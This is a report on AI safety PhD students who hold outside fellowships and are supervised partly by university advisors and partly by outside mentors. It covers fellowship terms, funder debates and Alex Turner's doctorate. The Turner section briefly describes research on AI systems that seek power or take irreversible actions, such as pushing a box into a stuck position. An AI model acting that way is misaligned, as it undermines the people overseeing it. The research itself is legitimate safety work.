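# AI safety PhD students with outside fellowships, nominal university advisors and outside mentors

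## What a PhD advisor does, and how the job came to be divided

In split supervision, a professor holds formal authority over a student's doctorate while someone outside the university guides the research. Some PhD students in AI safety, the research meant to keep AI systems (especially very capable ones) from causing serious harm, have worked this way. Typically, the student has a safety fellowship, which is multi-year funding from outside the university for PhD students who plan to work on AI safety. The university advisor (called a supervisor in the UK and much of Europe) is the professor formally responsible for the degree, but works on a subject other than AI safety. An outside mentor, a researcher at a nonprofit, an AI company or another institution, guides the research but has no formal standing in the degree.

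A student's funding and research advice can come from different places. A student with an outside fellowship may still meet a devoted professor every week, while one paid by the department to teach may get nearly all their research advice from elsewhere. The source of the money alone therefore doesn't show how much the professor advised the student.

### The jobs inside the job

*The EECS Graduate Student & the EECS Graduate Counselor* (2023), from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, calls the relation between research advisor and student "very similar to an apprenticeship". The comparison describes the learning well enough, but the advisor often also funds the student and later serves as their referee.

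Of the 2,217 computer and information scientists who finished doctorates in 2024, 57.7% gave research assistantships or traineeships as their main source of support, according to the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' table *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. Another 15.9% gave teaching assistantships, and 14.9% gave fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants. A research assistantship usually comes out of the advisor's grant, so the grant's topic tends to become the student's topic. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former student who quit a safety PhD in Germany warns that professors sometimes hire students for one specific project because a grant came through, which removes the freedom that makes a PhD attractive.

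An advisor also helps choose the research problem and gives feedback on method. The University of Washington's *How to get good advising*, a guide for computer science students, describes an advisor who often suggests the first research problem, meets the student about once a week and helps when the student is stuck, sometimes by reviewing code. Adam Gleave writes in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor should see almost at once how promising it is. A student with such a mentor can therefore learn something about the quality of an idea every week instead of twice a year.

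The advisor also has considerable power over formal approval. Under Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning PhD Handbook* (2026), the advisor grades the student's research as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and two unsatisfactory grades in a row can lead to dismissal. A student can also be dismissed for spending four years in the programme without an advisor, or for losing one and failing to find another within a semester or two. The advisor must belong to the programme's own faculty and hold an appointment in one of nine schools at the university, so a researcher employed only by a nonprofit or a company cannot fill the role, no matter how much they guide the student.

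In machine learning, the advisor is also usually an author on the student's papers, often listed last. The duties listed in UC Santa Cruz's *Graduate student mentoring responsibilities* (2006) include reference letters, a written evaluation at least once a year, and a stand-in supervisor during sabbaticals. Some duties concern the student's welfare. The University of Sheffield's *Responsibilities of the supervisor* requires a supervisor whose student has a Learning Support Plan to confirm having read it and to offer to discuss it.

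| Job | Ordinary machine learning PhD | Split supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Advisor's grant, or the department in return for teaching | Outside funder |
| Choice of problem | Student and advisor, often within a grant's topic | Student and outside mentor; the advisor can object |
| Feedback on method | Advisor, postdocs, lab mates | Mostly the outside mentor, with some help from the lab |
| Formal approval | Advisor and thesis committee | Advisor and thesis committee |
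| Co-authorship | Advisor and lab members | Outside mentor, sometimes the advisor |
| Recommendation letters | Advisor | Outside mentor and advisor |
| Progress and welfare | Advisor, with department staff | Still the advisor, who may see little of the work |

The right-hand column shows the pure form, and real arrangements are messier. Even in the pure form, only some of the jobs move. Approval and responsibility for the student's progress and welfare stay where they were, although the person responsible may now know the least about how the research is going.

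Dividing an advisor's work is not unusual. MIT EECS pairs every new graduate student with a faculty counselor in addition to the research advisor. UC Davis' *Mentoring Guidelines* (2016) separate an academic advisor, who explains degree requirements and reviews progress each year, from a major professor, who sets expectations and gives feedback. Lewis Hammond warned on a 2021 panel of four safety PhD students, published as AI Safety Support's *AI safety applying to graduate studies*, that postdocs may end up doing most of the supervising in the lab of a very busy or famous professor. In all of these cases, the people who share the job work for the university, which can ask them how the student is doing, whereas an outside mentor typically has no obligations to the university.

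### Funding and examination in the US and the UK

How much a distant advisor matters depends partly on the country. A US doctorate in machine learning commonly takes five or six years and begins with coursework. Georgia Tech gives students three years to find a thesis advisor. They pass a qualifying exam, based on a literature review, in about the second year and propose a thesis in about the fourth. At the University of Washington, every student starts with a temporary advisor and commonly settles on a permanent one early in the second year. The department guarantees three academic years of research or teaching assistantships, not including summers. New students in either programme have some time to find out which professors would tolerate a safety topic.

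A UK doctorate is shorter, usually three to four years, and the student normally starts research at once under a named supervisor, so the student has to find a tolerant professor before admission. Much of the public money reaches students through grants to universities, including those for Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit a group of students each year around a theme. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) wrote that places on a supervisor's own grant depend almost entirely on that supervisor's opinion, and thought that the centres look more at grades. UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, requires supervisors to help students submit the thesis within the funded period. Hammond, who was about halfway through a UK doctorate when the AI Safety Support panel met, called it "way too short" and very hard to extend.

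The final examination also differs between the US and the UK. Under Georgia Tech's *Curriculum* for the machine learning degree, a thesis committee of five faculty members, at least one from outside the programme, approves the written dissertation and runs the defence, which is a public seminar followed by an oral examination. In the US, the advisor normally sits on the committee. In the UK, two examiners, usually one from the university and one from elsewhere, read the thesis and question the student in a private oral examination called the viva. The supervisor is not normally an examiner. A UK supervisor therefore has less say in the examination, and a student whose supervisor knows little about the topic will have at least one examiner who should know it well.

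### From a keen advisor to a signature

Professors who take on safety students without working on safety themselves differ enormously. Some work in a neighbouring area, such as interpretability (the study of how neural networks function internally), find the student's question exciting, and can judge nearly everything about the project. Stephen Casper, another student on the AI Safety Support panel, thought such people were fairly easy to find, because many universities had supervisors whose research bore on safety even if they would not have called themselves safety researchers. He thought explicit safety papers differed from other papers relevant to safety only in framing and emphasis. Even students with such advisors need to learn elsewhere how to judge whether a result would matter for safety. Gleave argues that a PhD does very little to teach this, though it is very good at training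 people to predict whether a project will work.

Other professors do not share their students' interest in AI safety but let them pursue it. Pablo Moreno, who told the same panel that no one at Moreno's university really knew about AI safety, recommended looking first for a good supervisor, and then for one open-minded enough to let a student go to AI safety camps and conferences. Gleave says that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on pretty much any topic and has time to try two or more risky research agendas, but thinks that a lot of people waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work. But a student will probably drop an idea that the supervisor hates, even if it is good, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*.

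A nominal advisor signs the forms but gives little guidance on the content of the research. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* describes something close to this when it likens a weaker programme to "freedom and funding", in contrast to a structured programme with lots of support. A student with a nominal advisor is enrolled on a degree but has no apprenticeship unless someone else provides one. Gleave, an experienced researcher, estimates that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, but grants that a few learn quickly enough alone. This is only one person's estimate, but it gives a usable test. If the advisor offers less than this and nobody else makes up the difference, the student is in effect an independent researcher.

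The 2024 post on applying to PhDs rates advisors from very helpful to "net negative". A professor who micromanages students or pushes them towards sloppy papers plausibly does more damage than a nominal advisor who leaves a well-mentored student alone. A commenter on Gleave's post lists classes, lab mates, senior postdocs and peer review as other sources of training, and credits PhDs with teaching habits such as comparing against a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals, none of which needs an outstanding advisor.

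Only the student or the professor can say whether the advising is nominal. A publication list isn't enough to place a professor on this range, because a difference between the student's topics and the professor's can be a sign of healthy independence as easily as of neglect. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, an advice post by a PhD student in the field, urges students to build a research agenda different from their supervisor's.

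### Why the work moved outside

The most obvious reason for the division is that few professors worked on safety. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* is a list of people prospective students might approach, compiled by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It has 58 names, and its scope is broad enough to include machine learning security and interpretability. Most universities do not appear on it, and 24 of the 36 institutions that do have a single name, while UC Berkeley has five and Oxford four. A student at one of those 24 had one person to ask, who might have had no places or been a poor fit.

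Experienced advisers in the field also told students not to insist on a safety professor. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo wrote that alignment, the part of AI safety about making systems pursue intended goals, is "mentorship-constrained", so people with little research experience should look above all for the best mentor they can get, whether in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. Ngo thought this mentor might well be outside alignment, since most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on it. But because PhDs take a long time and advanced AI might arrive soon, Ngo added that PhD students should make sure the mentor "would be excited about supervising some kind of alignment-relevant research". Casper had similarly said in 2021 that students could give too much weight to finding an explicit safety supervisor and too little to finding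 a good one.

People can easily forget Ngo's condition when they pass the advice on. The advice supports choosing a keen advisor from a neighbouring field, but not a professor who will only sign the paperwork, because the argument depends on the student getting excellent mentoring in research skills. A nominal advisor provides none, so the outside mentor has to teach everything, from experimental method to the choice of problem.

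For the missing judgement about safety, Gleave sent students to safety conferences and workshops, to shared offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and to internships at safety nonprofits or on companies' safety teams, where they could find people who thought about such questions every day. This is a mild form of split supervision that supplements a working relationship with a professor. Gleave did not think outside mentors were plentiful either. Nonprofits such as Redwood and METR, which study the risks of advanced AI, often had fairly junior staff who might not be able to mentor well, and few people anywhere had both the skill to teach research judgement and the time to do it.

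Outside money made it easier to divide the advisor's job. A professor who pays a student from a grant needs work that fits the grant, whereas a student with a fellowship mainly needs the professor's time, and a nominal advisor gives little of that. But safety funding can still restrict the topic. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* uses money from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The topic for the first year and a half is fixed in advance, and the student, the supervisor and the funder then decide together what to investigate next.

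### What evidence there is

No dataset counts the students who have worked under split supervision. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table groups all fellowships, scholarships and dissertation grants together, regardless of who funded them, and doesn't record who guided the research. The 80,000 Hours list covers professors and doesn't give the number of students.

That leaves programme documents, first-person accounts and the author lists of papers. Handbooks and fellowship terms show what each party promised, which may differ from what they did. Students' own accounts give the only direct view of what happens week to week, but they come from people who chose to write, often on forums where AI safety researchers gather, and students with very good or very bad advisors have more reason to post. An author list can show that an outside mentor is named and a professor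 is not, but not who read the drafts or noticed that a student had stopped turning up. There is much more research on doctoral supervision in general, and it can suggest where trouble is likely, but it mostly concerns students in other fields whose supervisors were inside the university.

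## What the fellowships pay for and what they ask of the advisor

Funders of safety fellowships specified in detail what they would pay for but asked very little of the advisor. The two best-known schemes, from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, offered tuition and a living stipend for up to five years. A US doctorate in machine learning takes about that long, so a fellow could in principle finish without drawing on a professor's grant. The Future of Life Institute required the professor to confirm support for the student's safety research. The other funders don't appear to have required this, and none seems to have required the professor to know anything about AI safety.

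### Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded five classes of fellows from 2018 to 2022. *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a page of its grants database, lists $1.245 million for the first class, $2.325 million for the second, $2.3 million for the third, $1 million for the fourth and $1.84 million for the fifth. The total is $8.71 million. The database lists no later class.

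*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), a call for applications posted to a group for women in machine learning, offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal. Each year a fellow would get a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research expenses. Students who already had funding could also apply if the mission and the community appealed to them. Open Philanthropy planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year, so it evidently expected them to benefit from each other as well as from the money.

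Open Philanthropy picked ten fellows in 2020 from more than 380 applicants and expected each to cost about $230,000 over five years (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2020). In 2021 it had 397 applicants and reported choosing four, although its announcement profiles five people. The eleven fellows of 2022 cost less, about $167,000 each, probably because five of them also held Future of Life Institute fellowships and Open Philanthropy split their cost equally with the institute. Another 2022 fellow, Adam Gleave, was already in the fifth year of a doctorate at UC Berkeley. Gleave later advised that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on pretty much any topic, but he had fellowship money himself, at least towards the end of his doctorate.

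Open Philanthropy looked for academically excellent students who knew the technical material, reasoned carefully and wanted to focus their research on AI's large-scale, long-term effects. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which kinds of research would be most valuable.

### The Future of Life Institute's fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI and also funds research, has run fellowships since 2021. Under its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, winners of the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship get tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. At universities in the US, UK and Canada, they also get $40,000 a year to live on. A separate $10,000 fund covers research expenses such as travel and computing. FLI also reimburses shortlisted applicants for application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

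The scheme is small. FLI's list of winners has 17 names, eight of them from 2022 and two or three from each year since. Six of the 17 are listed at UC Berkeley and three at Oxford.

FLI defined its topic more narrowly than Open Philanthropy did. It funds "AI existential safety", which covers research on how AI might cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and technical work that could make such an outcome very unlikely. Interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system might behave catastrophically in new situations. Preventing self-driving car collisions doesn't count, and neither does making AI systems more capable in general, unless the work is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. On paper, then, a professor can't use the fellowship to add a student for ordinary machine learning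 research.

Applicants for FLI's 2025 round had to submit a research statement of up to three pages, with a technical specification of the proposed research and an argument that it would reduce existential risk, according to *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a copy of the terms from the grant-search company Granted AI. Students already doing a PhD also had to explain why their existing funding didn't allow such work. FLI asked for up to three referees and interviewed shortlisted applicants.

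Fellows also confirm that they know FLI considers it "a net negative for humanity" for a fellow to join a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies, and its view covers jobs on their safety teams. Fellows agree that if they take a job at one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay, including any stock options or bonuses, to a charity that both they and FLI accept.

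FLI says the pledge is meant to keep the research community free of financial conflicts of interest. The pledge could matter a good deal under split supervision, because some outside mentors work at these companies. Its wording concerns jobs after the fellowship, so having a mentor at Anthropic during the PhD doesn't obviously breach it. But students often hope that a good mentoring relationship will lead to a job on the mentor's team, and for an FLI fellow that job could cost half their pay.

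FLI took no applications in fall 2026. It wrote that it wanted to reassess the programme's direction, and gave no date for reopening. According to Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the pause applies to all its fellowships, including the postdoctoral ones and those on US-China AI governance.

It's hard to tell from FLI's published results what five years of these awards achieved. FLI credits its fellows with a deep and lasting impact and lists 15 papers, but 11 of them appear under the heading of a single lab, and another is a 2023 survey listed under Yawen Duan, who is in the class of 2026. Even a better list would be hard to interpret, since people who can win a competitive fellowship would probably have published good papers without it.

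### The Oxford scholarships and OpenAI's one-year award

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024, came closest to making split supervision part of its offer. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* describes plans for up to eight scholarships for students starting a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in 2019–20, with full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to join its other activities. Applicants first had to win a place in an ordinary Oxford department. FHI then invited scholarship applications from candidates the departments recommended.

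The supervisor did not need to be attached to FHI, according to *Future of Humanity Institute DPhil Scholarships for Home/EU or Overseas Students* (2018), a scholarship site's copy of the notice. FHI offered to cover fees and provide at least £19,000 a year for living costs, along with mentoring from its own researchers, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who coordinated the programme. Students would work in an office that FHI shared with the Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The arrangement was much like split supervision, with a supervisor in the department and research guidance from FHI. But FHI was part of Oxford, so the university could in principle ask either the mentors or the supervisor how the student was getting on.

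Many of these students would not have worked on AI. FHI accepted applicants from 70 degree programmes, from philosophy to neuroscience, and had only a weak preference for its existing areas, which included AI safety. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that appears elsewhere in this report, which recommended a grant of $939,263 for new doctoral positions at FHI (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*, 2020). In an online discussion of safety scholarships, one participant guessed that only about 15% of the impact of FHI's scholarships and its programme for research scholars came from the funding. The guess was not based on data, but it fits an offer that featured desk space and mentoring so prominently.

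OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme launched in December 2023 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, included a shorter and more generous fellowship. It offered graduate students $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students instead of through their universities, so that they could decide how to use it. It also planned an online chat group and office hours with its researchers, which would have given students some outside advice, though much less than a regular mentor provides. OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship if it went well, but students could not count on that, so the one-year award could not replace an advisor's grant for a whole PhD.

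### What students could apply for in late 2026

A student looking for multi-year funding in December 2026 has fewer options than a student had in 2021. The broadest is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which covers much more than PhDs and accepts applications all year from people in any country. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, and a short budget. Coefficient Giving wants to fund only people for whom its money makes a difference. These include students whose other funding comes with serious conditions, such as limits on their research focus or a requirement to teach. It may turn down a promising student who already has equivalent support.

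The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation and conflict involving several AI systems or people, still runs a PhD fellowship but has cut it back sharply. The first round offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition, according to *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, the second round kept the $40,000 but dropped tuition, and the foundation reserved the stipend for a number of exceptional candidates. It topped up other stipends to the same level, so a student with $25,000 from elsewhere would have received $15,000. The third round, *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, is open until 20 December 2026 and covers neither tuition nor a stipend. Fellows receive $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and invitations to events. The award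 lasts a year, and fellows can apply to extend it. This may be very useful to students who already have a funded place, but they will still depend on the grant that pays for it.

OpenAI has moved away from long awards too. The pilot safety fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April is for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, and runs for about five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. Some newer PhD money goes straight into a professor's lab. *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (UVA School of Data Science) reports that the company Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia's Aikyam Lab to work on interpretability and safety. The lab already studies the topic, so the student's supervision isn't split.

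### What the advisor has to promise

| Scheme | Required of the advisor or university | Required of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship | No stated duty | An interest in AI's long-term impacts as a central focus of research |
| Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship | Advisor confirms support for the student's safety research | Report of about one page each summer; annual workshops; the pledge about later jobs |
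| University of Oxford's FHI scholarships | Department makes an offer and recommends the student | Satisfactory academic progress |
| OpenAI's graduate fellowship | No stated duty | Short email every quarter; public results at the end |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 round | University confirms enrolment and any existing stipend | Research that stays on cooperative AI |
| Coefficient Giving's career funding | No stated duty | News of any other income or change in enrolment |

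FLI's condition is the only one in the table about the professor's attitude to the research. The terms, in the copy that Granted AI published, require an advisor "who can confirm to us that they will support the student's work". A student with several advisors needs this confirmation from all of them. If the student changes advisor, the new one must confirm as well, or the fellowship stops. First-year students, who often rotate between labs before settling, need only what FLI calls an "existence proof", meaning one professor who would back the work.

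The condition protects students from a professor who plans to redirect them to something else. But "support" could mean anything from meeting the student every week and reading every draft to simply agreeing not to object, and a professor who meant either could sign in good faith. FLI asked for more in its postdoc fellowship, which requires a mentor at the host institution to commit in writing "to mentor and support the applicant", according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI may have thought the word "mentor" unnecessary for PhD students because universities already expect advisors to advise. A nominal advisor does not meet that expectation, but could still truthfully give FLI everything it asked for.

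The terms also don't mention outside mentors. An FLI fellow might get nearly all their guidance from a researcher at a nonprofit, but FLI would have a confirmation only from the professor. This makes the fellowship easy to combine with split supervision, but it also means nobody has promised the funder that they will mentor the student.

### Whether the money buys freedom of topic

In the same online discussion that produced the 15% guess, an anonymous proponent of safety scholarships argued that students who bring their own money are in the best position to negotiate for good supervision, a good university and research freedom. The proponent also thought PhD students compared well with the other early-career people funders were already supporting, because they needed less supervision than independent researchers or master's students, produced more publishable work, and were more likely to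 stay in AI safety. The proposal was for at most three scholarships a year. To address the worry that only weaker students lack funding, the proponent suggested restricting the money to people who had got into a top-ten university.

A sceptic doubted that the money would give students much freedom, especially in the US, where good candidates rarely go without funding. Even students with their own funding usually need to work on something that excites their supervisor, or the supervisor will help them less. The sceptic thought the money might do more good by saving students time, for instance by letting them live closer to campus or pay for help with chores.

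The proponent answered that students would choose supervisors already interested in safety, such as Marcus Hutter or Jacob Steinhardt. I think this concedes a lot, because the student's freedom then comes mainly from the supervisor's interest. A student with such a supervisor may not need special funding.

The proponent also argues that a keen PhD student is one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new topic, and this argument fits students with outside fellowships better than the other one does. A student who costs the professor nothing is presumably in a stronger position to try.

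The proponent had also counted Open Philanthropy's fellows among the safety researchers whom funders already supported. Catherine Olsson, one of the two grant investigators for the 2020 class, corrected this, writing that the fellows were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. Open Philanthropy's published profiles support her correction. In the 2020 class, Cody Coleman worked on making machine learning cheaper, and Stanislav Fort worked on the science of deep learning and its uses in physics, from X-ray astronomy to quantum computing, but Dan Hendrycks was trying to identify the components of safe AI. Open Philanthropy also had a scheme with a more explicit safety purpose. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships* lists a 2018 grant of about $159,000 over two years for two researchers, as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety.

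Olsson's correction matters when looking for cases of split supervision, because an Open Philanthropy fellow whose advisor worked outside AI safety may well have worked outside it too, in which case the advisor could have been a perfect match. The fellowship let students decide what mattered, and many chose to work on something other than safety research.

How much a student gains from outside money probably depends on what funding they would otherwise have. A strong applicant to a US department that guarantees several years of funding gains little security, but may avoid teaching or having to work on a grant's topic. Coefficient Giving's rule about restrictive funding targets this situation. In the UK, where a place can depend on a supervisor's own grant, outside money may decide whether the student can start at all. Cecil Abungu, who received a grant for a Cambridge PhD on law and AI, told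 Coefficient Giving that without it "I would probably have to do other kinds of work to finance my PhD". His account supports the sceptic's idea that the money buys time, although the funder chose it as a success story and it comes from law rather than machine learning.

Computing costs also limit the student's freedom. FLI's $10,000 fund must cover both travel and computing, while OpenAI allowed $75,000 for computing and research in a single year. A student doing theory or experiments on small models could manage on $10,000. One who needs to train or repeatedly test large models would probably still depend on the professor's machines or a mentor's employer, and whoever provides the computing has some say over what the student runs on it.

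### Whether professors mean what they promise

In 2024 alignment researchers argued online about whether a professor's promise of support was worth much. The argument began when someone suggested that funders give talented young people several years to look for new approaches to alignment, with little evaluation along the way. One participant, who could recommend grants, replied that this sounded a lot like an exploratory PhD and offered to consider funding students who wanted to do one. Guaranteed money such as FLI's would reduce the pressure to please a funder, and students who worried about drifting from the field's priorities could work from one of the AI safety offices in Berkeley, Boston or London.

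A critic thought FLI's condition was reasonable, even necessary, but saw a serious problem with it. The critic argued that academics have an incentive to be dishonest when it brings them money for projects or students, so some will promise to support work they don't really want. The critic knew roughly a dozen of the professors in FLI's directory of academics interested in existential safety, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work. The critic also objected to the required technical specification, because nobody can specify an approach they haven't discovered yet, and wanted funders to say outright that journals, conferences and professors could not judge whether the work had succeeded.

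Another participant was a little more hopeful and could recommend three or four of the listed professors, provided they agreed at the outset that the work was exploratory and that the student could publish nothing, or only a small fixed number of papers. About ten more seemed possible but not ideal. Most of the rest had written nothing to suggest that they knew what the core problems were. This participant thought a student might still sensibly do a PhD for the stable income, but a funder who wanted new approaches to the core problems would be foolish to pay for one. A PhD made more sense if the funder wanted steady progress on existing approaches and a respectable publication record.

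The participant who favoured exploratory PhDs also had reservations about the alternative of giving young researchers one to three years of money with no questions asked. This might not work without good mentoring, useful feedback, support from other researchers and, where necessary, access to the most advanced models. A university at least provides a supervisor whose reputation depends partly on the student doing well.

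Nobody in the argument gave an example of a professor who had promised support and then withheld it. The numbers are the participants' guesses about people they knew slightly, and they concern a rare and demanding kind of research. A student who wants to run interpretability experiments and publish them at machine learning conferences needs much less from an advisor, and many more professors could sincerely agree to provide it.

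Still, the critic is right about the incentive. A funded student requires very little from a professor, and a short confirmation to FLI requires even less. For split supervision, the more likely problem is a professor who sincerely promises support, never interferes, and has almost nothing to offer on the research. FLI could not have told that professor from an enthusiastic one by the confirmation alone. It would have had to ask how often the professor planned to meet the student, who would read the drafts, and who would advise on safety if the professor couldn't.

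## Documented cases and how common the arrangement was

Alex Turner began a computer science PhD at Oregon State University in 2016 and finished it six years later with a dissertation on AI alignment. He changed advisor, topic and source of income during the PhD, and wrote publicly about most of this, some of it as it happened. His case is an unusually detailed example of a student bringing a safety topic to a department outside the field and finding much of the safety guidance elsewhere. His supervision was only mildly split, because the professor who took him on also co-wrote his papers.

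### How Alex Turner changed advisors

By early 2018 Turner was in his second year and had a paid research position in a lab, working on molecules. He had become worried about advanced AI and applied for a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research group at UC Berkeley. CHAI asked applicants for a strong mathematical background, which Turner didn't think he had, and a research proposal. He had not yet read any AI safety results, so he applied mainly to find out what he needed to learn. He opened a 29-page paper on open problems, picked the one that interested him most and had an idea for it after about twenty minutes. He suspected the idea was either old or wrong and ran experiments to look for flaws in it, but the results supported it.

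Then Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, asked Turner why he was working on molecules. He put off thinking about the question for a week, and when he did, he realised he didn't want to spend another four years on his current topic.

Turner admired his advisor, whom he did not name, but they disagreed about whether it was important to prepare safety measures for more advanced AI. He suspected the professor wouldn't support a change of area. Leaving the lab meant giving up his pay, with no promise of funding after the summer. If nobody else took him on, he might have to drop out or borrow tens of thousands of dollars. He later recalled thinking that missing the internship would be worse than expulsion.

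To prepare for the conversation, Turner consulted friends, the university's confidential advice services, and safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. He looked for intelligent people who disagreed with him. He also imagined regretting the move a year later, so that he could list the likely reasons and address them in advance.

The advisor argued against both the move and alignment research in general, but didn't take it personally and accepted that the decision was Turner's. The lack of funding seems to have been a bigger threat than the professor's reaction. Another student, who had spent years proving theorems and was about to start a summer internship at a safety nonprofit, replied to Turner that talking to their own advisors had been easier. Those advisors knew nothing about AI, so they had no real opinion on whether AI safety mattered. A student changing topic may find an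 advisor with no view of AI safety easier to deal with than an expert who has considered the arguments and rejected them.

Prasad Tadepalli, another Oregon State professor, became Turner's new advisor. Turner spent the summer of 2018 with CHAI, working under both Tadepalli and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a safety researcher there. His university advisor and outside mentor were therefore involved in the same project from the start, which students can't count on.

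Turner was equally careful about his thesis committee. In 2019 he told another student that he had chosen professors who were easy to get along with and seemed likely to be receptive to longer-term concerns about AI. His department let him choose the committee members. The other student, who was in Australia, didn't know whether students there had much say in the choice.

### Who paid for Turner's research and who guided it

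Turner's new topic did not come with a steady research assistantship. In his third year he was supporting himself as a teaching assistant, and he applied for outside money to replace one or more terms of teaching. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to people working on risks to humanity's long-term future, lists a $30,000 award to him in its April 2019 grant report. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained his reasons for the grant at some length.

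Habryka liked how Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked people what he should study, and started on unsolved problems long before he had covered the usual background. He wrote up his ideas clearly and sought criticism early. But Habryka was much less keen on the research itself. He thought it very unlikely to bring much progress on what he considered the core problems of alignment, and some other researchers he had talked to agreed. He recommended the grant because people whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work, and he would probably have refused it or offered less without their support.

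The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in September 2020 and $30,000 more in spring 2021, for a total of $90,000. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report, Habryka still had doubts about the approach by the second grant, but Turner's results had made him more open to it. Habryka didn't mention Turner's advisor when he explained the first grant. He judged Turner by his public writing and by what other alignment researchers thought of it.

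They were divided over research on impact measures, which are rules meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, gives the system an ordinary goal, such as crossing a room, and penalizes actions that change its ability to achieve a range of other, randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. In one simple test, the system can reach its target quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or more slowly by going around the box. The penalty makes the system go around, even though nobody has told it that the box matters.

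Turner wrote the first paper on this method with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. He explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that he didn't know at the time why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect the things people care about. To find out, he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) with Tadepalli and three other co-authors. CHAI supported Turner and two of those three, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. Turner also had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and another nonprofit, and Tadepalli had a grant from the US National Science Foundation. The paper's acknowledgements list 29 people who gave feedback, including Hadfield-Menell, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, who worked at a safety nonprofit.

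Tadepalli was more than a nominal advisor. He co-wrote both papers, and in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner thanked him for both advice and freedom. Turner seems to have got his sense of which safety questions were worth asking mainly from outside. He said on AXRP that he had more of an instinct for noticing when a concept was confused or an important argument lacked detail than his colleagues at Oregon State, whom he counted as outside the alignment community. He described his sense of what to look into as partly an acquired taste, but didn't say who had helped him acquire it.

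### What Turner thought went wrong

In 2022, Turner published a retrospective on his PhD. It begins with a long list of mistakes from the last four years, and omits the first two years because including them would have made the list far too long.

He thought he had deferred too much. He had spent years trying to catch up on the mathematics and physics that thinkers he admired already knew, as though he owed a debt. When a respected person wrote something confusing, he assumed he was misreading it. He also worried about upvotes and about commenters criticising his posts harshly. Setting out to become respected had been a sensible plan at first, because he trusted other people's feedback more than his own taste, but he later realised how deeply that aim had taken hold.

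Turner's other serious mistake was staying on comfortable problems. He enjoyed proving theorems with clear boundaries, whether or not they mattered for alignment, and thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier". By 2022 he considered attainable utility preservation pointless for aligning human-level AI, though he was still proud of it as research.

Turner presented these mistakes as his own and didn't blame them on having an advisor from outside the field. In the retrospective, he mentions his advisor only as someone who would let him work on AI safety. He had also heard good advice at the time. In 2019 Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for AXRP, suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and decided to read more papers first. Habryka publicly questioned the direction of Turner's research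 the same year.

A professor who shared those doubts could have raised them every week, which neither Filan nor Habryka was in a position to do. That is a weakness of depending on outsiders. But a safety expert might just as easily have encouraged Turner to carry on, because in 2019 the field hadn't agreed on whether impact measures were a good topic. Hadfield-Menell and DeepMind's safety team had both worked on them with him, and the researchers Habryka consulted were divided.

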